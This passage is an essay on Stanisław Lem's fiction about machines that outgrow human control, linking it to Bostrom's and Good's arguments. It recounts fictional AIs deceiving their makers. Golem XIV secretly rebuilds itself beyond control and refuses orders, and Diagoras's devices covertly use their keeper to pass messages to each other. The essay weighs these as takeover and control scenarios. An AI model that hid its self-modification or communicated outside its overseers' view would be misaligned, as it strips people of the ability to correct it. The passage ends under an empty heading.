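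## Lem's machines that surpass their makers

The regulator in *Summa Technologiae* manages an economy without understanding it. Lem also wrote fiction about machines that understand far more than their makers do. The makers lose control even though none of these machines sets out to rule people.

Lem's 1961 story "Lymphater's Formula" appears in Spanish in *Máscara* (1996) and in English in *The Truth and Other Stories*. Ammon Lymphater, a shabby former academic, follows a stranger who has just bought some scientific journals and asks to look through them. Over coffee, he explains what he is afraid of finding in them.

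### What the ants knew

Lymphater thinks that builders of artificial brains went wrong by copying the human one. He says that an ant that has never seen an elephant would describe it as a very large ant. He prefers to start from insects, which are born able to do almost everything they will need to do. People spend half their lives learning, and even Einstein's child starts out as ignorant as any other baby. Insects could not build on their advantage because air reaches their cells through narrow tubes, which can supply only a small body with room for a tiny nervous system.

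Inherited knowledge is also limited to situations that an animal's ancestors met. Lymphater therefore asks whether any animal knows something it neither inherited nor learned. Shentarl, a dying expert on ants, tells him of one case. A colleague called Willinson was transporting red ants from the Amazon when his jeep fell into a crevice and the ants spilled onto a rocky plateau. The species had never left the jungle, but some of the ants immediately began to build traps suited to the one insect they could hunt on the plateau.

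Willinson reports that between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of the ants did this, and that nearly all of them stopped when the weather turned cold. He had about a thousand ants, so Lymphater's theory rests on two to four of them, though a repeat of the experiment gave the same figures. Lymphater then finds similarly low rates in reports of telepathy, though he attributes 95 per cent of those reports to hysteria and fraud. This part of the story has no scientific basis, because nobody has shown that telepathy exists.

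Lymphater reasons that if such an ability is possible, natural selection should have spread it, so something must have stood in the way. He concludes that the chemical reaction behind it works best at the point where proteins coagulate, which kills the animal. Evolution proceeds by small changes, each of which has to leave a living creature, but an engineer can skip the steps in between. Lymphater gives the wheel as another example, since half a wheel is useless and no animal has grown one.

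If engineers can reach designs that evolution could not, we can infer little from the human brain about how capable a mind can be. This part of the argument does not depend on telepathy. For example, nerves carry signals at up to about 120 metres per second, while signals in a computer travel more than a million times faster.

Van Gaelis, who won a Nobel Prize for a machine that reacts like a child of fourteen months, refuses to support the project. Lymphater loses his university post and starts drinking, until a relative leaves him a plantation in Brazil. He spends the proceeds, about a million, on 28,000 components that fill his laboratory and attic. The finished machine has no senses, but it speaks to him through a disconnected loudspeaker and knows what he is thinking. Its knowledge spreads at the speed of light, so it will know all about the Sun after eight minutes and about the nearest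 star after four years.

### Superfluous people

The machine promises not to hurt anyone, because it does not want to be a parricide. It explains that evolution could not produce it directly and first had to make people who could build it. Lymphater finds this worse than hostility. The machine could answer every question, leaving inventors, philosophers and teachers with nothing to do. People would come to depend on it and stop developing. Expecting it to serve them would be like putting human science at the disposal of eels.

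Lymphater concludes too quickly that if people lose their place as discoverers, they will have nothing left worth doing. People still play chess, although a phone can beat the world champion. Science is a harder case, because its results matter as well as the pleasure of finding them, but people would still have to understand a proof for themselves. His worry about dependence is more serious. He expects that if people got in the machine's way, it would treat them as they treat mosquitoes, without hatred. Their only protection would be the machine's promise, which they could not enforce.

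He destroys the machine the same night and pours acid over the remains. The machine knows his decision as soon as he makes it and does nothing to stop him. It says that it will return because other people will build it again, so it does not care whether it exists today or in a thousand years.

Krywak, in *„Formuła Lymphatera” Stanisława Lema* (2006), partly takes the machine's side. He treats a higher mind as nature's next goal after man, and argues that whatever can be done will eventually be done. On this view Lymphater is a tool of evolution, and nobody can judge him for building the machine. But natural selection has no goals, and Lymphater himself calls it blind. The idea that people exist to build the machine comes from the machine itself, which is not neutral. Krywak also notes that nobody else has seen the machine, so Lymphater could equally well be a genius or an escaped asylum patient.

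### "Someone else will build it"

Lymphater accepts the machine's prediction, so he has spent twenty-seven years searching the journals for a successor. He reasons that he followed a trail of clues, without divine inspiration, and that anyone can follow it again. Some of those who do may keep their machine, and only one has to.

How much this proves depends first on whether the secret can be kept. Prokop in *Krakatit* could not rid the world of his explosive by keeping quiet, and Lymphater is in much the same position. Lymphater's formula is so short that two equations on a napkin would explain it to a mathematician, and Van Gaelis has heard the whole plan. His silence also does some harm, because the next inventor will get no warning. But a convincing warning would have to show that the machine works, which would encourage others to build one.

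The claim that someone else will do it is strongest for cheap inventions. Lymphater built his machine at home with one private fortune, and no government would have noticed. A machine that needed its own power station and thousands of engineers would be much easier to prevent, because only a few states could build one and they could watch each other. Even in this story, Lymphater needed a road accident, a dying man's frankness and an unexpected inheritance to succeed, which may be why no successor has appeared in twenty-seven years.

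The remaining assumption is about coordination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody rediscovers the formula every thirty years. If half of the discoverers destroy their machines, the first surviving machine appears after about 60 years on average. If nine in ten destroy them, it takes about 300 years, and if 99 in 100 do, about 3,000. The machine is right that it will return if the rediscoveries go on forever. But the wait depends on what people do, and they could use the time to become less dependent or learn to build something safer.

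People do not always do what they can. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. People often use the belief that someone else will build a machine as an excuse for building it first. Lymphater never does. He thinks the machine is inevitable but destroys it anyway, which is consistent if he cares when it arrives.

### Diagoras and his two devices

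Another of Lem's inventors, Doctor Diagoras, appears in the memoirs of Ijon Tichy, a space traveller who attracts eccentric scientists. Diagoras wants to make an independent device that improves itself and thinks spontaneously, instead of a copy of the human mind. He builds and studies one version after another but can't understand what they are doing. Two of them have been using him, without his knowledge, to communicate with each other.

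Keeping the devices apart would not have stopped messages from passing between them. Anyone who observes one machine and then treats another differently because of what he saw has carried a message between them. Unlike Vinge's confined machine, Diagoras's devices don't need to persuade their keeper, and he can't refuse to pass on a message that he doesn't know he is carrying. To prevent this, he would have to stop studying the devices, which is what he built them for.

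The creatures eventually kill Diagoras, whereas Lymphater's machine lets its maker destroy it. Krywak attributes this difference to how the two men worked. Diagoras bred his creatures much as evolution would have, and they inherited its highest law, the struggle to survive. Lymphater built something that evolution could not produce. This is a reasonable guess about where a survival drive might come from, but it fits Lem's best-known thinking machine badly, because that machine is also the product of artificial evolution and shows little sign of such a drive.

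### The strategists who lost interest in war

Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete work in 1981. The full English text appears in *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem's collection of introductions to books that do not exist. *Golem XIV* consists of two lectures by a computer, with forewords and an afterword by people who knew it.

Irving Creve, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tells the history. In the 1980s an American general proposes a single machine to direct the country's entire military, economic and political strategy, and Congress pays for it. The Pentagon receives no reports of similar work in the Soviet Union and concludes that the Russians must be hiding it very well. When Soviet scientists deny building such a machine, the Pentagon takes the denial for a smokescreen. No evidence could therefore persuade the United States to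 stop an arms race that it is running largely against itself.

Engineers cannot design a mind cleverer than their own, so they breed one. The federal computer network, working at night when it is quiet, produces sixty-five generations of programs in barely ten years. The builders want the resulting machines to be loyal, so they build in obedience to the President and concern for the national interest as something like instincts. They do this instead of teaching ethics, on the theory that a man can change his opinions but cannot abolish his sexual urge by an act of will.

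A professor called Eldon Patch warns that a sufficiently intelligent machine will question every value its builders have given it. If it cannot oppose a command directly, it will find a way around it, as people get around their own instincts by using contraception. The government tries to discredit Patch. A computer "of unimpeachable morals" then passes every test designed to subvert it, which calms the public. But these results are weak evidence against Patch's claim, which concerned only machines above a certain threshold, and this one may have been below it.

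In Lem's *Golem XIV*, the military computer Golem XII measures a general's intelligence and then refuses to work with him, so the Pentagon dismantles it. Its successor, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in American supremacy, and repeats this when the staff threaten to dismantle it too. A still more powerful machine, Honest Annie ("Annie" is short for "annihilator"), completes nine months of education and then stops answering anyone. The Army's machine tells Congress that universal disarmament is the best guarantee of peace, and a general tries to attack it. The programme has cost $276 billion, and the machines it produced are philosophers.

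Golem XIV and Annie end up on permanent loan to MIT. In an anonymous second foreword, someone close to the Pentagon adds what Creve left out, that Golem had secretly rebuilt itself until its makers had no working means of control. When a committee of Congress asked why it had told nobody, Golem answered that Daedalus had not told Minos about "certain properties of feather and wax" either. Nothing terrible happens to the builders after they lose control.

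### Letters from nobody

Golem's first lecture is about human beings. Lem has Golem argue that organisms exist to carry the genetic code, whereas people assume that the code exists to make organisms. Each body protects the code for a while, passes it on and falls apart. The kind of body hardly matters, and a pine tree can carry the code as well as a whale can.

Golem argues that the variety of life comes from errors in copying the genetic code. If the first single-celled creatures had copied it perfectly, they would still be the only inhabitants of the planet. Golem calls evolution "an error that errs" and compares the code to a letter that nobody wrote and nobody was meant to read. Golem also denies that evolution has made progress, because it thinks the later creatures are more complicated but worse engineered. An alga lives directly on sunlight, while an eagle lives on mice, which eat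 plants, which live on sunlight as the alga does.

In this account, human ancestors lost many of the instincts that guide other animals, and intelligence compensated by letting them work out what to do. They developed cultures to replace the missing instincts, and they attributed the cultures' rules to gods and spirits because they would not have felt bound by rules they knew they had invented.

The idea that organisms serve their genes became famous three years later with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Golem attributes part of it to the molecular biologists of its audience's time. Human life could still have value if Golem is right, because a thing's origin does not determine its worth. People can use their intelligence for music or mathematics, whatever originally made it useful.

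Golem's comparison with itself matters more for the question of control. Its builders wanted a strategist and did not care what kind of mind came with it. Persons were likewise incidental to the genetic code. In both cases, a process that selected for one result also produced a being able to pursue something else. The Pentagon's loyalty tests could not rule this out, because they measured the machines' behavior, not what the machines would care about once they became more intelligent.

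Golem says that people will soon be able to rewrite the genetic code, and will then have to choose between remaining as they are, under the care of minds greater than their own, and changing themselves until little that is human remains. It is unclear whether the second option would count as an existential risk under Bostrom's definition, because the species would disappear but its descendants might realise more of its potential than people ever could.

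### Zones of silence

In its second long lecture, the forty-third of the series, Golem says that intelligence grows in levels rather than smoothly, and that the levels are separated by barriers it calls zones of silence. A mind can improve within its level by adding more of what it already has, but to reach the next level it has to change how it is built. It cannot know beforehand whether it will emerge as a higher mind, get stuck or fall apart. The paths also branch, and some lead nowhere.

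A mind might first try the crossing to a higher level on a copy of itself. But if the copy succeeded, the original probably could not understand its report. Golem has this problem with Honest Annie, which is on a higher level. It has tried several times to communicate with Annie, and the results have rather disappointed it. Annie no longer needs outside electricity because it has learned to produce energy by thinking. Golem has paused its own ascent for now so that it can still talk to people.

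In the afterword, dated 2047, Creve's former colleague Richard Popp describes a plot to destroy both machines. The conspirators suffer a series of unlikely accidents, apparently arranged by one of the machines, and never carry out their attack. Later Golem abruptly stops speaking. People cannot tell whether it has crossed the next barrier, destroyed itself in the attempt or had enough of them.

Suppose a mind has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each crossing and values each new level three times as much as the one below. On average the bet is worth taking every time, since 0.8 × 3 is more than 1. But a mind that always takes it has about a one-in-three chance of surviving five crossings and a one-in-nine chance of surviving ten. A lone machine that reasoned this way would probably destroy itself. Of a hundred such machines, about eleven would survive all ten crossings, so the barriers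 would protect people much less in a world with many machines.

### Golem and the pursuit of power

According to Bostrom, agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means. Golem does so only in part.

| Useful means | What Golem does |
|---|---|
| Staying in existence | Refuses orders under threat of destruction, but later makes itself impossible to control |
| Keeping its goals | Rejects the goals its builders gave it |
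| Improving itself | Rebuilds itself repeatedly and in secret |
| Acquiring resources | Makes do with the building and electricity it receives |
| Gaining power over people | Shows no interest |

The open refusal is the strangest detail, because a machine that wanted above all to survive would have pretended to be loyal until nobody could dismantle it, especially after what happened to Golem XII.

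One fictional machine cannot refute a claim about what *many* agents would do, but it could show a gap in the claim if Lem gave a believable reason for the machine's restraint. Creve's reason is that Golem shares only one human trait, an intense and purely intellectual curiosity. This isn't enough to explain the restraint, because curiosity has no natural limit, and a curious machine could always use more computers, energy and experiments. Bostrom's machine turns the solar system into a calculator only to solve a problem, and Dneprov's Suema picked up a scalpel for research.

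Golem is harmless because it needs few resources to satisfy its curiosity. The next barrier holds it back, and more hardware would not help it cross. It gets little from people, and according to Popp it knows that it can learn nothing essential from them. Annie doesn't even need their electricity. If superhuman minds were really like this, they would have little reason to fight anyone for resources. But this is an assumption about the physics and mathematics of thinking, and nothing in present-day computing supports it. Companies now make their systems more capable largely by giving them more chips and more power.

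The book disagrees more sharply with the orthogonality thesis. Several machines, built by different firms, independently lose interest in war as they become more intelligent. A witness tells the court that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave", much as Wiener had warned. Golem's own explanation is that real intelligence can question its own basis. But a mind needs some standard to reject a goal, and Bostrom would ask where that standard came from. A strategist that judged its devotion to American supremacy by what best served American supremacy would remain devoted. Golem evidently has another standard, perhaps logical consistency or curiosity, which its builders must have bred into it without noticing, and they could have bred in something much worse the same way.

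Lem also had a literary reason not to make Golem a conqueror. He wanted a machine that would spend its time lecturing about human beings. But almost everything readers learn about Golem's intentions comes from Creve, who is fond of it and grateful to it. Golem models the people it talks to well enough to predict what they will say, and it has already deceived its builders about its own construction. Readers would therefore expect Creve to say that Golem has no interest in power whether or not this was true.

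Even a machine without ambition can have power over people. If Golem or Annie stopped the plot, it could presumably stop other human projects too. People are safe because the machines do not care to interfere, and Lymphater refused to accept that kind of safety.

### Chain reactions and staircases

The second foreword to *Golem XIV* compares the growth of a mind to a nuclear chain reaction. Below a certain size the reaction dies out, and above it each split atom causes more than one other to split. The same arithmetic applies to Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose each improvement a machine makes to itself enables another that is *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total stays below 10, and if *k* is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

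Good expected *k* to remain high enough for the process to leave people far behind. Lem agrees that there is a threshold, and his machines cross it. But in his account *k* drops again near the top of every level, and the machine then has to risk a leap. Growth is therefore fast within each level but stops near the top, either for a long time or permanently.

The two accounts differ in how much time people have to react. In Good's version, the first machine must be safe because there may be no time to correct it. Lem's version allows pauses, and people at MIT spend years talking with a mind that is far above theirs but can still communicate with them. But they do not control how long the pause lasts, and they learn nothing that would help them extend it.

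"Technological singularity" refers to several different ideas, and *Golem XIV* fits some of them better than others. It contradicts Kurzweil's smooth exponential curve. It begins like Good's intelligence explosion but departs from it at the first barrier. It is closest to Vinge, who thought that people could not foresee what would happen once greater minds existed, though in Lem the machines can't foresee what minds greater than their own would bring either.

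Recent evidence does not settle whether Good or Lem was right. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to a report covered by Decrypt (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). The company said that AI wrote most of its production code, though a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and that its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. But Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind later said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

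Both statements can be true. If each advance is harder than the last, help from AI may be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise slow down. In that case *k* is above zero, but nobody has shown that it has reached 1. Progress would also rise steadily in the middle of one of Lem's steps, and a barrier would become visible only when a laboratory ran into it.

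## Lem's swarms and evolving weapons

Golem XIV grew too intelligent to care about military work and so refused to do it. Lem also described weapons with hardly any intelligence in *The Invincible* (1964), an essay from the 1980s and the novel *Peace on Earth*, and explained how they could defeat intelligent opponents.

### The crew that forgot how to eat

The *Invincible*, a heavily armed cruiser with a crew of eighty-three, lands on the planet Regis III to look for its sister ship, the *Condor*, which has stopped reporting. The searchers find the *Condor* with nearly everyone dead. There are tooth marks in the soap, and the doctors are sure that most of the crew starved, although the larders are full.

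Fish live in the sea, but nothing lives on land. What looks like a ruined city turns out to be a mass of metal with no room for inhabitants. Then one of the *Invincible*'s own men loses his memory and becomes as helpless as a newborn.

*Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* (Hayles, 2020) summarises an explanation proposed by Dr Lauda, a scientist on board. Millions of years ago, a ship from another star system landed on Regis III. Its living crew died, but its machines kept going and could make new machines with modifications. They fought the local animals and one another. Lem calls this necroevolution, meaning evolution by selection among lifeless machines.

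Energy decided who won. The machines came to live on sunlight, and a small machine needs less of it. This isn't quite enough to explain the result, because a small machine also catches less light, but geometry supplies the rest. Suppose a machine one metre tall collects half the sunlight it needs. A copy ten centimetres tall has a hundredth of the surface but only a thousandth of the bulk to power, so it collects five times what it needs. A big brain adds to the bill. The large, clever machines therefore died out, and the "city" is what remains of one line of them. The winners were tiny metal "flies" that can join together into clouds. (In Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" the dwarfs lost, because they stopped working at sunset.)

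Lem says little about how the machines reproduce, and Hayles thinks he was more interested in who would win and why. She adds that computer models of fish and birds have since supported his idea of the swarm. Each animal responds only to its four or five nearest neighbours, following rules that fit in a few lines of code, yet the group moves in complicated ways.

Hayles also remarks that the most intelligent species on Earth has tended to do best, but this depends on how success is measured. Ants and bacteria have also spread across the world, and they did so much earlier than people and without thinking.

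### Why Rohan leaves the planet alone

A single fly is harmless, but a large cloud of them generates an electromagnetic field strong enough to wipe the memory of a brain or a computer. The *Condor*'s crew forgot how to open a tin, and probably also forgot that the food inside would relieve their hunger. They all became as helpless as babies at about the same time, so nobody was left who could feed them.

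Such a weapon does the most harm to those who rely most on learning. It also makes heavy weapons a liability. The *Invincible*'s commander, Horpach, sends out the Cyclops, an unmanned vehicle that fires antimatter. It burns great holes in the cloud, but more flies fill them, and the cloud's field eventually scrambles the vehicle's electronic brain. The Cyclops becomes a danger to its own ship, and the crew have to destroy it.

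Four men are still missing and almost certainly dead. Horpach leaves it to his first officer, Rohan, to decide whether to risk another life to make sure. Hayles points out that this choice assumes that people on a ship need to believe their comrades will come for them, and that no man can replace another. The flies are interchangeable, so burning a million of them does the swarm no significant harm.

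Rohan goes himself, on foot, with a device that makes his brain seem blank to the cloud. He finds nobody alive, but he watches the flies for a long time and concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us" and that people should leave the planet as it is.

He has good reasons. The cloud did not plan to kill anyone, so revenge would make as little sense as punishing a storm, and more fighting would kill more men and gain nothing. Pozdnyakov, a Russian critic, notes that Lem starts from the old plot of a war with hostile aliens and then undoes it by making the enemy lifeless. *The Invincible*, a page on Lem's official website, draws the moral that machines fight by reflex until they destroy themselves, while reasoning beings can stop. On this reading, the crew's intelligence does help them in the end, because it lets them stop fighting.

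But Rohan's conclusion is workable because the flies show no sign of leaving Regis III, whereas anyone who met such a cloud on Earth would have nowhere to withdraw to.

### Two curves that cross

In *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, Lem (1983) pretends to summarise a military history published in 2105. He says he is hiding this dangerous knowledge by publishing it as science fiction, which nobody takes seriously.

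The first part explains why ever more advanced weapons made the superpowers less safe. Complicated systems break down, and Lem says a breakdown is certain if a system has a million parts and each fails one time in a million. The true chance is about 63 per cent per use, and the chance of at least one breakdown in five uses is over 99 per cent. Engineers normally find weak points through trial runs, but nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. Speed made matters worse, because "lightning-fast systems made lightning-fast mistakes" that nobody had time to correct.

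Meanwhile the price of military aircraft rose. An aeroplane cost about as much as a good car in the First World War and as much as thirty in the Second. Aircraft for the year 2000 were expected to cost a billion dollars each, and at that price a superpower could afford only twenty to twenty-five new planes over the next eighty years. In Lem's history, genetically engineered bacteria then start to produce computer circuits smaller than a fly's egg, and a handful of them costs no more than a handful of corn. Once modest intelligence is nearly free and heavy weapons are nearly unaffordable, armies replace soldiers with huge numbers of small machines. The change is easier because young people in rich countries no longer want to die for their countries.

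The new soldiers are "synsects", short for synthetic insects. Lem's historians marvel that anyone tried to build artificial intelligence, since 97.8 per cent of jobs need only a command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise. A digger wasp shows all of these when she paralyses a cricket, digs a burrow, inspects it for damp and ants, drags the cricket in and lays an egg on it. Lem thinks she may have enough nerve tissue to drive a lorry to a distant city.

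Lem's example of the wasp also shows what instinct can't do, though perhaps he didn't intend it to. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a wasp's cricket a little way off while she was inspecting her burrow. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and did this some forty times as he kept moving the cricket. An enemy who knew a synsect's routine could exploit it in the same way. Lem's joke about researchers who taught computers to hold conversations has aged badly, since that line of work led to the most capable AI systems now in use.

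Lem has a point about ordinary soldiers, though. An intelligent soldier may decide to run away, whereas a bee will sting to defend its hive even though stinging kills it.

Nuclear weapons also give small soldiers an advantage. Lem cites the meteorite that struck the Earth 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out but at least 700,000 of about 750,000 insect species survived. He infers that the more destructive a force is, the smaller anything must be to survive it. Synsects can burrow underground before an explosion and crawl out afterwards. Some fight like locusts, each following its own program without orders. Others travel separately and assemble into a weapon at the target, so there is nothing worth shooting down on the way. They get into gun barrels and fuel tanks, and even a brave man with a grenade can do little against them.

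People lose control of these armies in two stages. At first they design the synsects themselves, but later other machines design them, test them in combat and send them for mass production. By then an army is as complicated as a forest, and no general can inspect it, let alone command it. Governments retire their officers. Some of these officers join the terrorist underground, and police machines modelled on a cockroach hunt them down.

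### Weather without a culprit

Once weapons are as small as dust and pollen, attacks can look like natural misfortunes. A swarm can divert rain clouds or push a hurricane towards a coast. When cattle die of disease, nobody can tell whether the outbreak is natural. Capturing a synsect, or synthetic insect, doesn't settle the matter, because it can't be questioned like a human saboteur. Some governments even stage disasters at home and make them look artificial so that their own citizens will blame the enemy.

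Nuclear deterrence depended on knowing whom to retaliate against. Suppose a country suffers twenty disasters in a year, one of which is an attack, and cannot tell which. If it retaliates for all of them, it will be wrong nineteen times and start several wars, but if it never retaliates, attackers go unpunished. Better ways of identifying attacks would help, and in Lem's account a growing share of the world's scientists work on this, but the weapons improve as well. The line between war and peace disappears because nobody declares war or stops fighting, and no government can prove to its voters whether it is at war.

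Secret attacks have a drawback that Lem doesn't discuss. A government that hides its role in a drought can't use the drought to demand anything, because the demand would reveal that role. Such weapons are therefore useless for conquest or blackmail and suit only slow attrition. A line in Lem's earlier novel *His Master's Voice*, "The thin starve before the fat lose weight," describes this kind of attrition.

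He also explains why the powers don't negotiate an end to the arms race. An offer to give up a weapon makes the other side suspect that a newer one exists. Negotiating a treaty takes longer than inventing a weapon, so any treaty is out of date by the time the parties sign it, as if the ancients had banned Greek fire just as gunpowder appeared. Fear that somebody else would get there first was enough to drive the race without any general or arms company choosing it, as it was for the states that armed the Newts.

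The argument about delay works better against treaties that name particular devices than against treaties that name effects. For example, a ban on setting fire to cities would have covered gunpowder as well as Greek fire.

### The arms race moves to the Moon

*Peace on Earth* (Lem, 1987) retells much of the essay and adds a solution. Under the Geneva Agreement, the powers disarm completely on Earth and move their arms race to the Moon. Each country gets a sector there, where machines design, build and improve weapons by themselves, using sunlight for power and lunar rock for raw material. An international body, the Lunar Agency, watches the borders, and nobody may visit.

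Governments don't know what their own sectors contain, or how it compares with what their rivals have. The agreement relies on this "doctrine of ignorance". A state that can't estimate its chances will not risk a war. If it wants its weapons back, it has to ask the Agency, which alerts everyone else.

Monitoring is the weak point, because any system that guards the weapons could be attacked and so needs its own guard, which needs another. The planners settle for two rings of surveillance, one around the sectors and one around the first ring. Neither monitors what is evolving inside the sectors. Ijon Tichy, the space traveller who narrates the story, considers the arrangement absurd, since an unknown arsenal is useless in politics and the powers might as well have disarmed.

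Not knowing what is happening on the Moon keeps the peace for a while, but then people become frightened. They fear that the lunar sectors may have learned to signal to each other through moonquakes, and that they might combine against Earth with nothing to gain, much as cancer arises in a body. The Agency puts the odds at one in two hundred million, but nobody believes the figure. It sends probes, which vanish without transmitting any pictures. It then sends Tichy, with orders to stay in orbit and work through remote-controlled bodies. He lands anyway, and a lunar weapon cuts the connection between the halves of his brain. He can't remember what he saw. The half that controls his left hand may remember, but it uses the hand mostly to communicate insults.

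Tichy also brings home some dust in his spacesuit. It multiplies unnoticed in the air and water, and when it reaches a certain concentration it erases every computer program on Earth. Satellites fail first, then telephones, banks and cars. Kramer, an American secret agent who has been watching Tichy, tells him that the dust has no more intelligence than any other virus. The best weapons programs in the world had fought each other on the Moon for years, and the winners were parasites, which did the most damage for their size. Programs on Earth had much poorer defences and could not resist them.

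The dust leaves living things alone, but nobody designed it to. The Moon had no life, so the parasites never had to compete with living things. Kramer says that otherwise they would have butchered everyone, "along with the antelopes, ants, sardines, and grass". The powers had left the choice of weapons to a process that favored whatever destroyed its rivals, and humanity survived because the testing ground happened to be lifeless.

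The quarantine also failed because of the inspection. Frightened governments sent a man to check on the dust, and it left the Moon with him. Diagoras similarly carried messages between his devices by studying them. Letting inspectors in from the start, when the weapons were still large enough to see, would have been safer, but the agreement depended on ignorance of the weapons.

Kramer expects someone to find an antidote within a year and the arms makers to start again. If so, this isn't an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Lem probably underestimates how bad that year would be. Kramer compares the result to the early nineteenth century, but the world then had little more than a billion people to feed, and it had the horses and hand tools to do it.

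### Danger without intelligence

Lem's three works share the idea that things that understand nothing can be extremely good at surviving, killing or spreading. If people let them multiply, vary and compete, the survivors may be more than people can handle, even if no one ever builds a mind greater than a human one. Lem had already admired this kind of competence in *Summa Technologiae*. In the book's conclusion, quoted by Gizmodo, he compares the genetic machinery of cells with brains on speed, stability, economy of material and much else, and finds that "chromosomal systems manifest superiority over brain ones".

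The standard takeover argument explains the danger by superior intelligence. In Nautilus, Billings describes Yudkowsky's fear that artificial *minds* might rapidly destroy the planet. Bostrom's machine gathers resources because it has worked out that they will help it reach its goal. The flies on Regis III behave in the same way, but they gather energy because flies that gathered less left fewer copies. The orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, since they have no final goal that their builders could have got right. Correction also fails for a different reason. Bostrom's machine resists it, whereas a swarm has no headquarters or switch, and there is nobody to persuade.

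Lem's argument therefore needs a weaker assumption about minds and a stronger one about reproduction. It also seems to lead to a smaller danger, because a mindless opponent can't anticipate countermeasures. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, but vaccination had eradicated it by 1980 because the virus could not anticipate the campaign or hide from it. A superintelligent enemy presumably could. But bacteria have repeatedly evolved resistance to new antibiotics within a few years without anticipating anything, so the danger depends largely on whether the swarm changes faster than people can study it. In Lem's plots, people either withdraw or expect a cure, and extinction would be harder to cause without something that searches for the survivors.

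The essay on weapons also supports the thesis less well than the two novels do. An individual synsect is as stupid as a termite, but the computers that command the armies outperform field marshals. A system that plans a war better than any general is highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, wherever the intelligence is located. Hayles likewise describes "swarm intelligence" in the clouds of flies. The dust in *Peace on Earth* supports the thesis most clearly, because it plans nothing.

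### Drones and the talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after a week of UN talks in Geneva, governments agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. Many countries and humanitarian organisations had hoped for far more. Humanitarian groups also warn that military AI is advancing much faster than diplomacy. Lem expected arms talks to fall behind weapons in this way.

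Present-day drones meet some of Lem's premises. They cost far less than the tanks they destroy, so his two price curves have crossed for at least part of the battlefield. Some can follow a target after losing contact with the operator, which is what he meant by a fire-and-forget weapon. They have also made it dangerous for soldiers to gather. But they are much larger than insects, and small ones run out of power quickly. Investigators can also often trace the wreckage to a manufacturer, whereas Lem imagined a hurricane that could not be traced to an attacker.

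Above all, no drone builds another drone. Designs change fast in wartime, but engineers make the changes and armies decide which models to order, so the process is closer to cattle breeding than to necroevolution. A government that wanted to end a drone war could close factories and cut off the supply of chips and batteries. Rohan had no factories to close or supplies to cut off on Regis III. The negotiators in Geneva could ban weapons that make their own successors while no army depends on them. The ban would still apply as new models appeared, because it would not be limited to named models.

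## Who read whom

Čapek's mountains of tacks resemble Bostrom's paperclips, and Lem's secretive regulator has a counterpart in a story by Isaac Asimov. These similarities don't show that one writer borrowed from another, because both may have read the same third author, or each may have worked out the idea alone.

A missing citation is weak evidence that a writer did not know a work. On 5 May 1950, Wiener gave a talk on stage to introduce a student performance of *R.U.R.* at MIT. Yet Nemenyi (2023), in *Robot Makes Free*, finds no mention of Čapek in Wiener's first two books on cybernetics, published in 1948 and 1950.

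### Rossum abroad

*R.U.R.* opened in New York on 9 October 1922, less than two years after its premiere, and ran for 184 performances. It ran for another 127 in London, from April to August 1923. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, counts translations of the play into more than thirty languages. In 1924 the Russian novelist Aleksei Tolstoy staged his own version, *Revolt of the Machines*. *War with the Newts* reached English speakers even faster. Maslen (1987), in *Proper Words in Proper Places*, dates the first English translation to 1937, a year after the Czech original.

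American reviews were mixed, and some papers thought Čapek was Hungarian or Russian, according to Blackbird (2022), an online literary journal that has republished the play. One item, reprinted as Blackbird's *Russians at Large*, describes an inventor who goes into "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". The producers quoted admirers of the play. In Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (2022), Alexander Woollcott calls it "murderous social satire", and the critic of *The Call* takes it as an attack on industrial society.

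These audiences did not all get the same version of the play. Three English texts are dated 1923, and Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) shows that both American ones cut Alquist's long final speech, while the British one kept it. Bolton's *Prove You're Not a Robot* (2024) adds that the first translators primly avoided sex and violence, and recommends a complete version from 1990. Asimov and Wiener therefore probably knew a version without the Robot leader Damon.

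The Spectator's *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923) made a good objection to the plot's dependence on a single copy of a formula. The reviewer compared it to a tragedy in which Mr Ford loses the formula for his motors, and argued that a factory making Robots by the hundred thousand would surely have at least a hundred printed copies. But those copies would have left the human characters worse off. Helena couldn't have burned the secret, the Robots could have gone on making more Robots, and Domin would have had nothing to trade.

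On 21 June 1923 the London theatre held a public debate about the play's meaning, with the writers G. K. Chesterton and Bernard Shaw and a politician, Commander Kenworthy. According to The Spectator (1923), Chesterton assumed the play was about capitalism. He feared a "super-Robot" who might end up producing exactly what he liked and starving everybody else, but expected the people to rise and remove him. This fear resembles the severe case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. But Chesterton's remedy fails in the play itself, where workers rise up and governments send armed Robots against them.

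Kenworthy found lessons about the madness of war and the need for internationalism. That reading is odd because only the Robots in *R.U.R.* succeed as internationalists. Shaw's contribution is harder to establish. Gizmodo's *Part-Time Robot (1923)* reprints a newspaper item from August 1923 in which Shaw offers to be a Robot for two hours a day, so that he can turn a wheel and think about his next play. He wanted everyone to share the drudgery that Domin wanted to abolish.

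As far as these reports show, nobody in the debate asked whether people might actually build artificial workers. Čapek did little to encourage the question, replying that he had been more interested in men than in Robots. English-speaking audiences quickly adopted his word and his plot, but they mostly treated his account of lost control as a comment on factories and war.

### Asimov's answer

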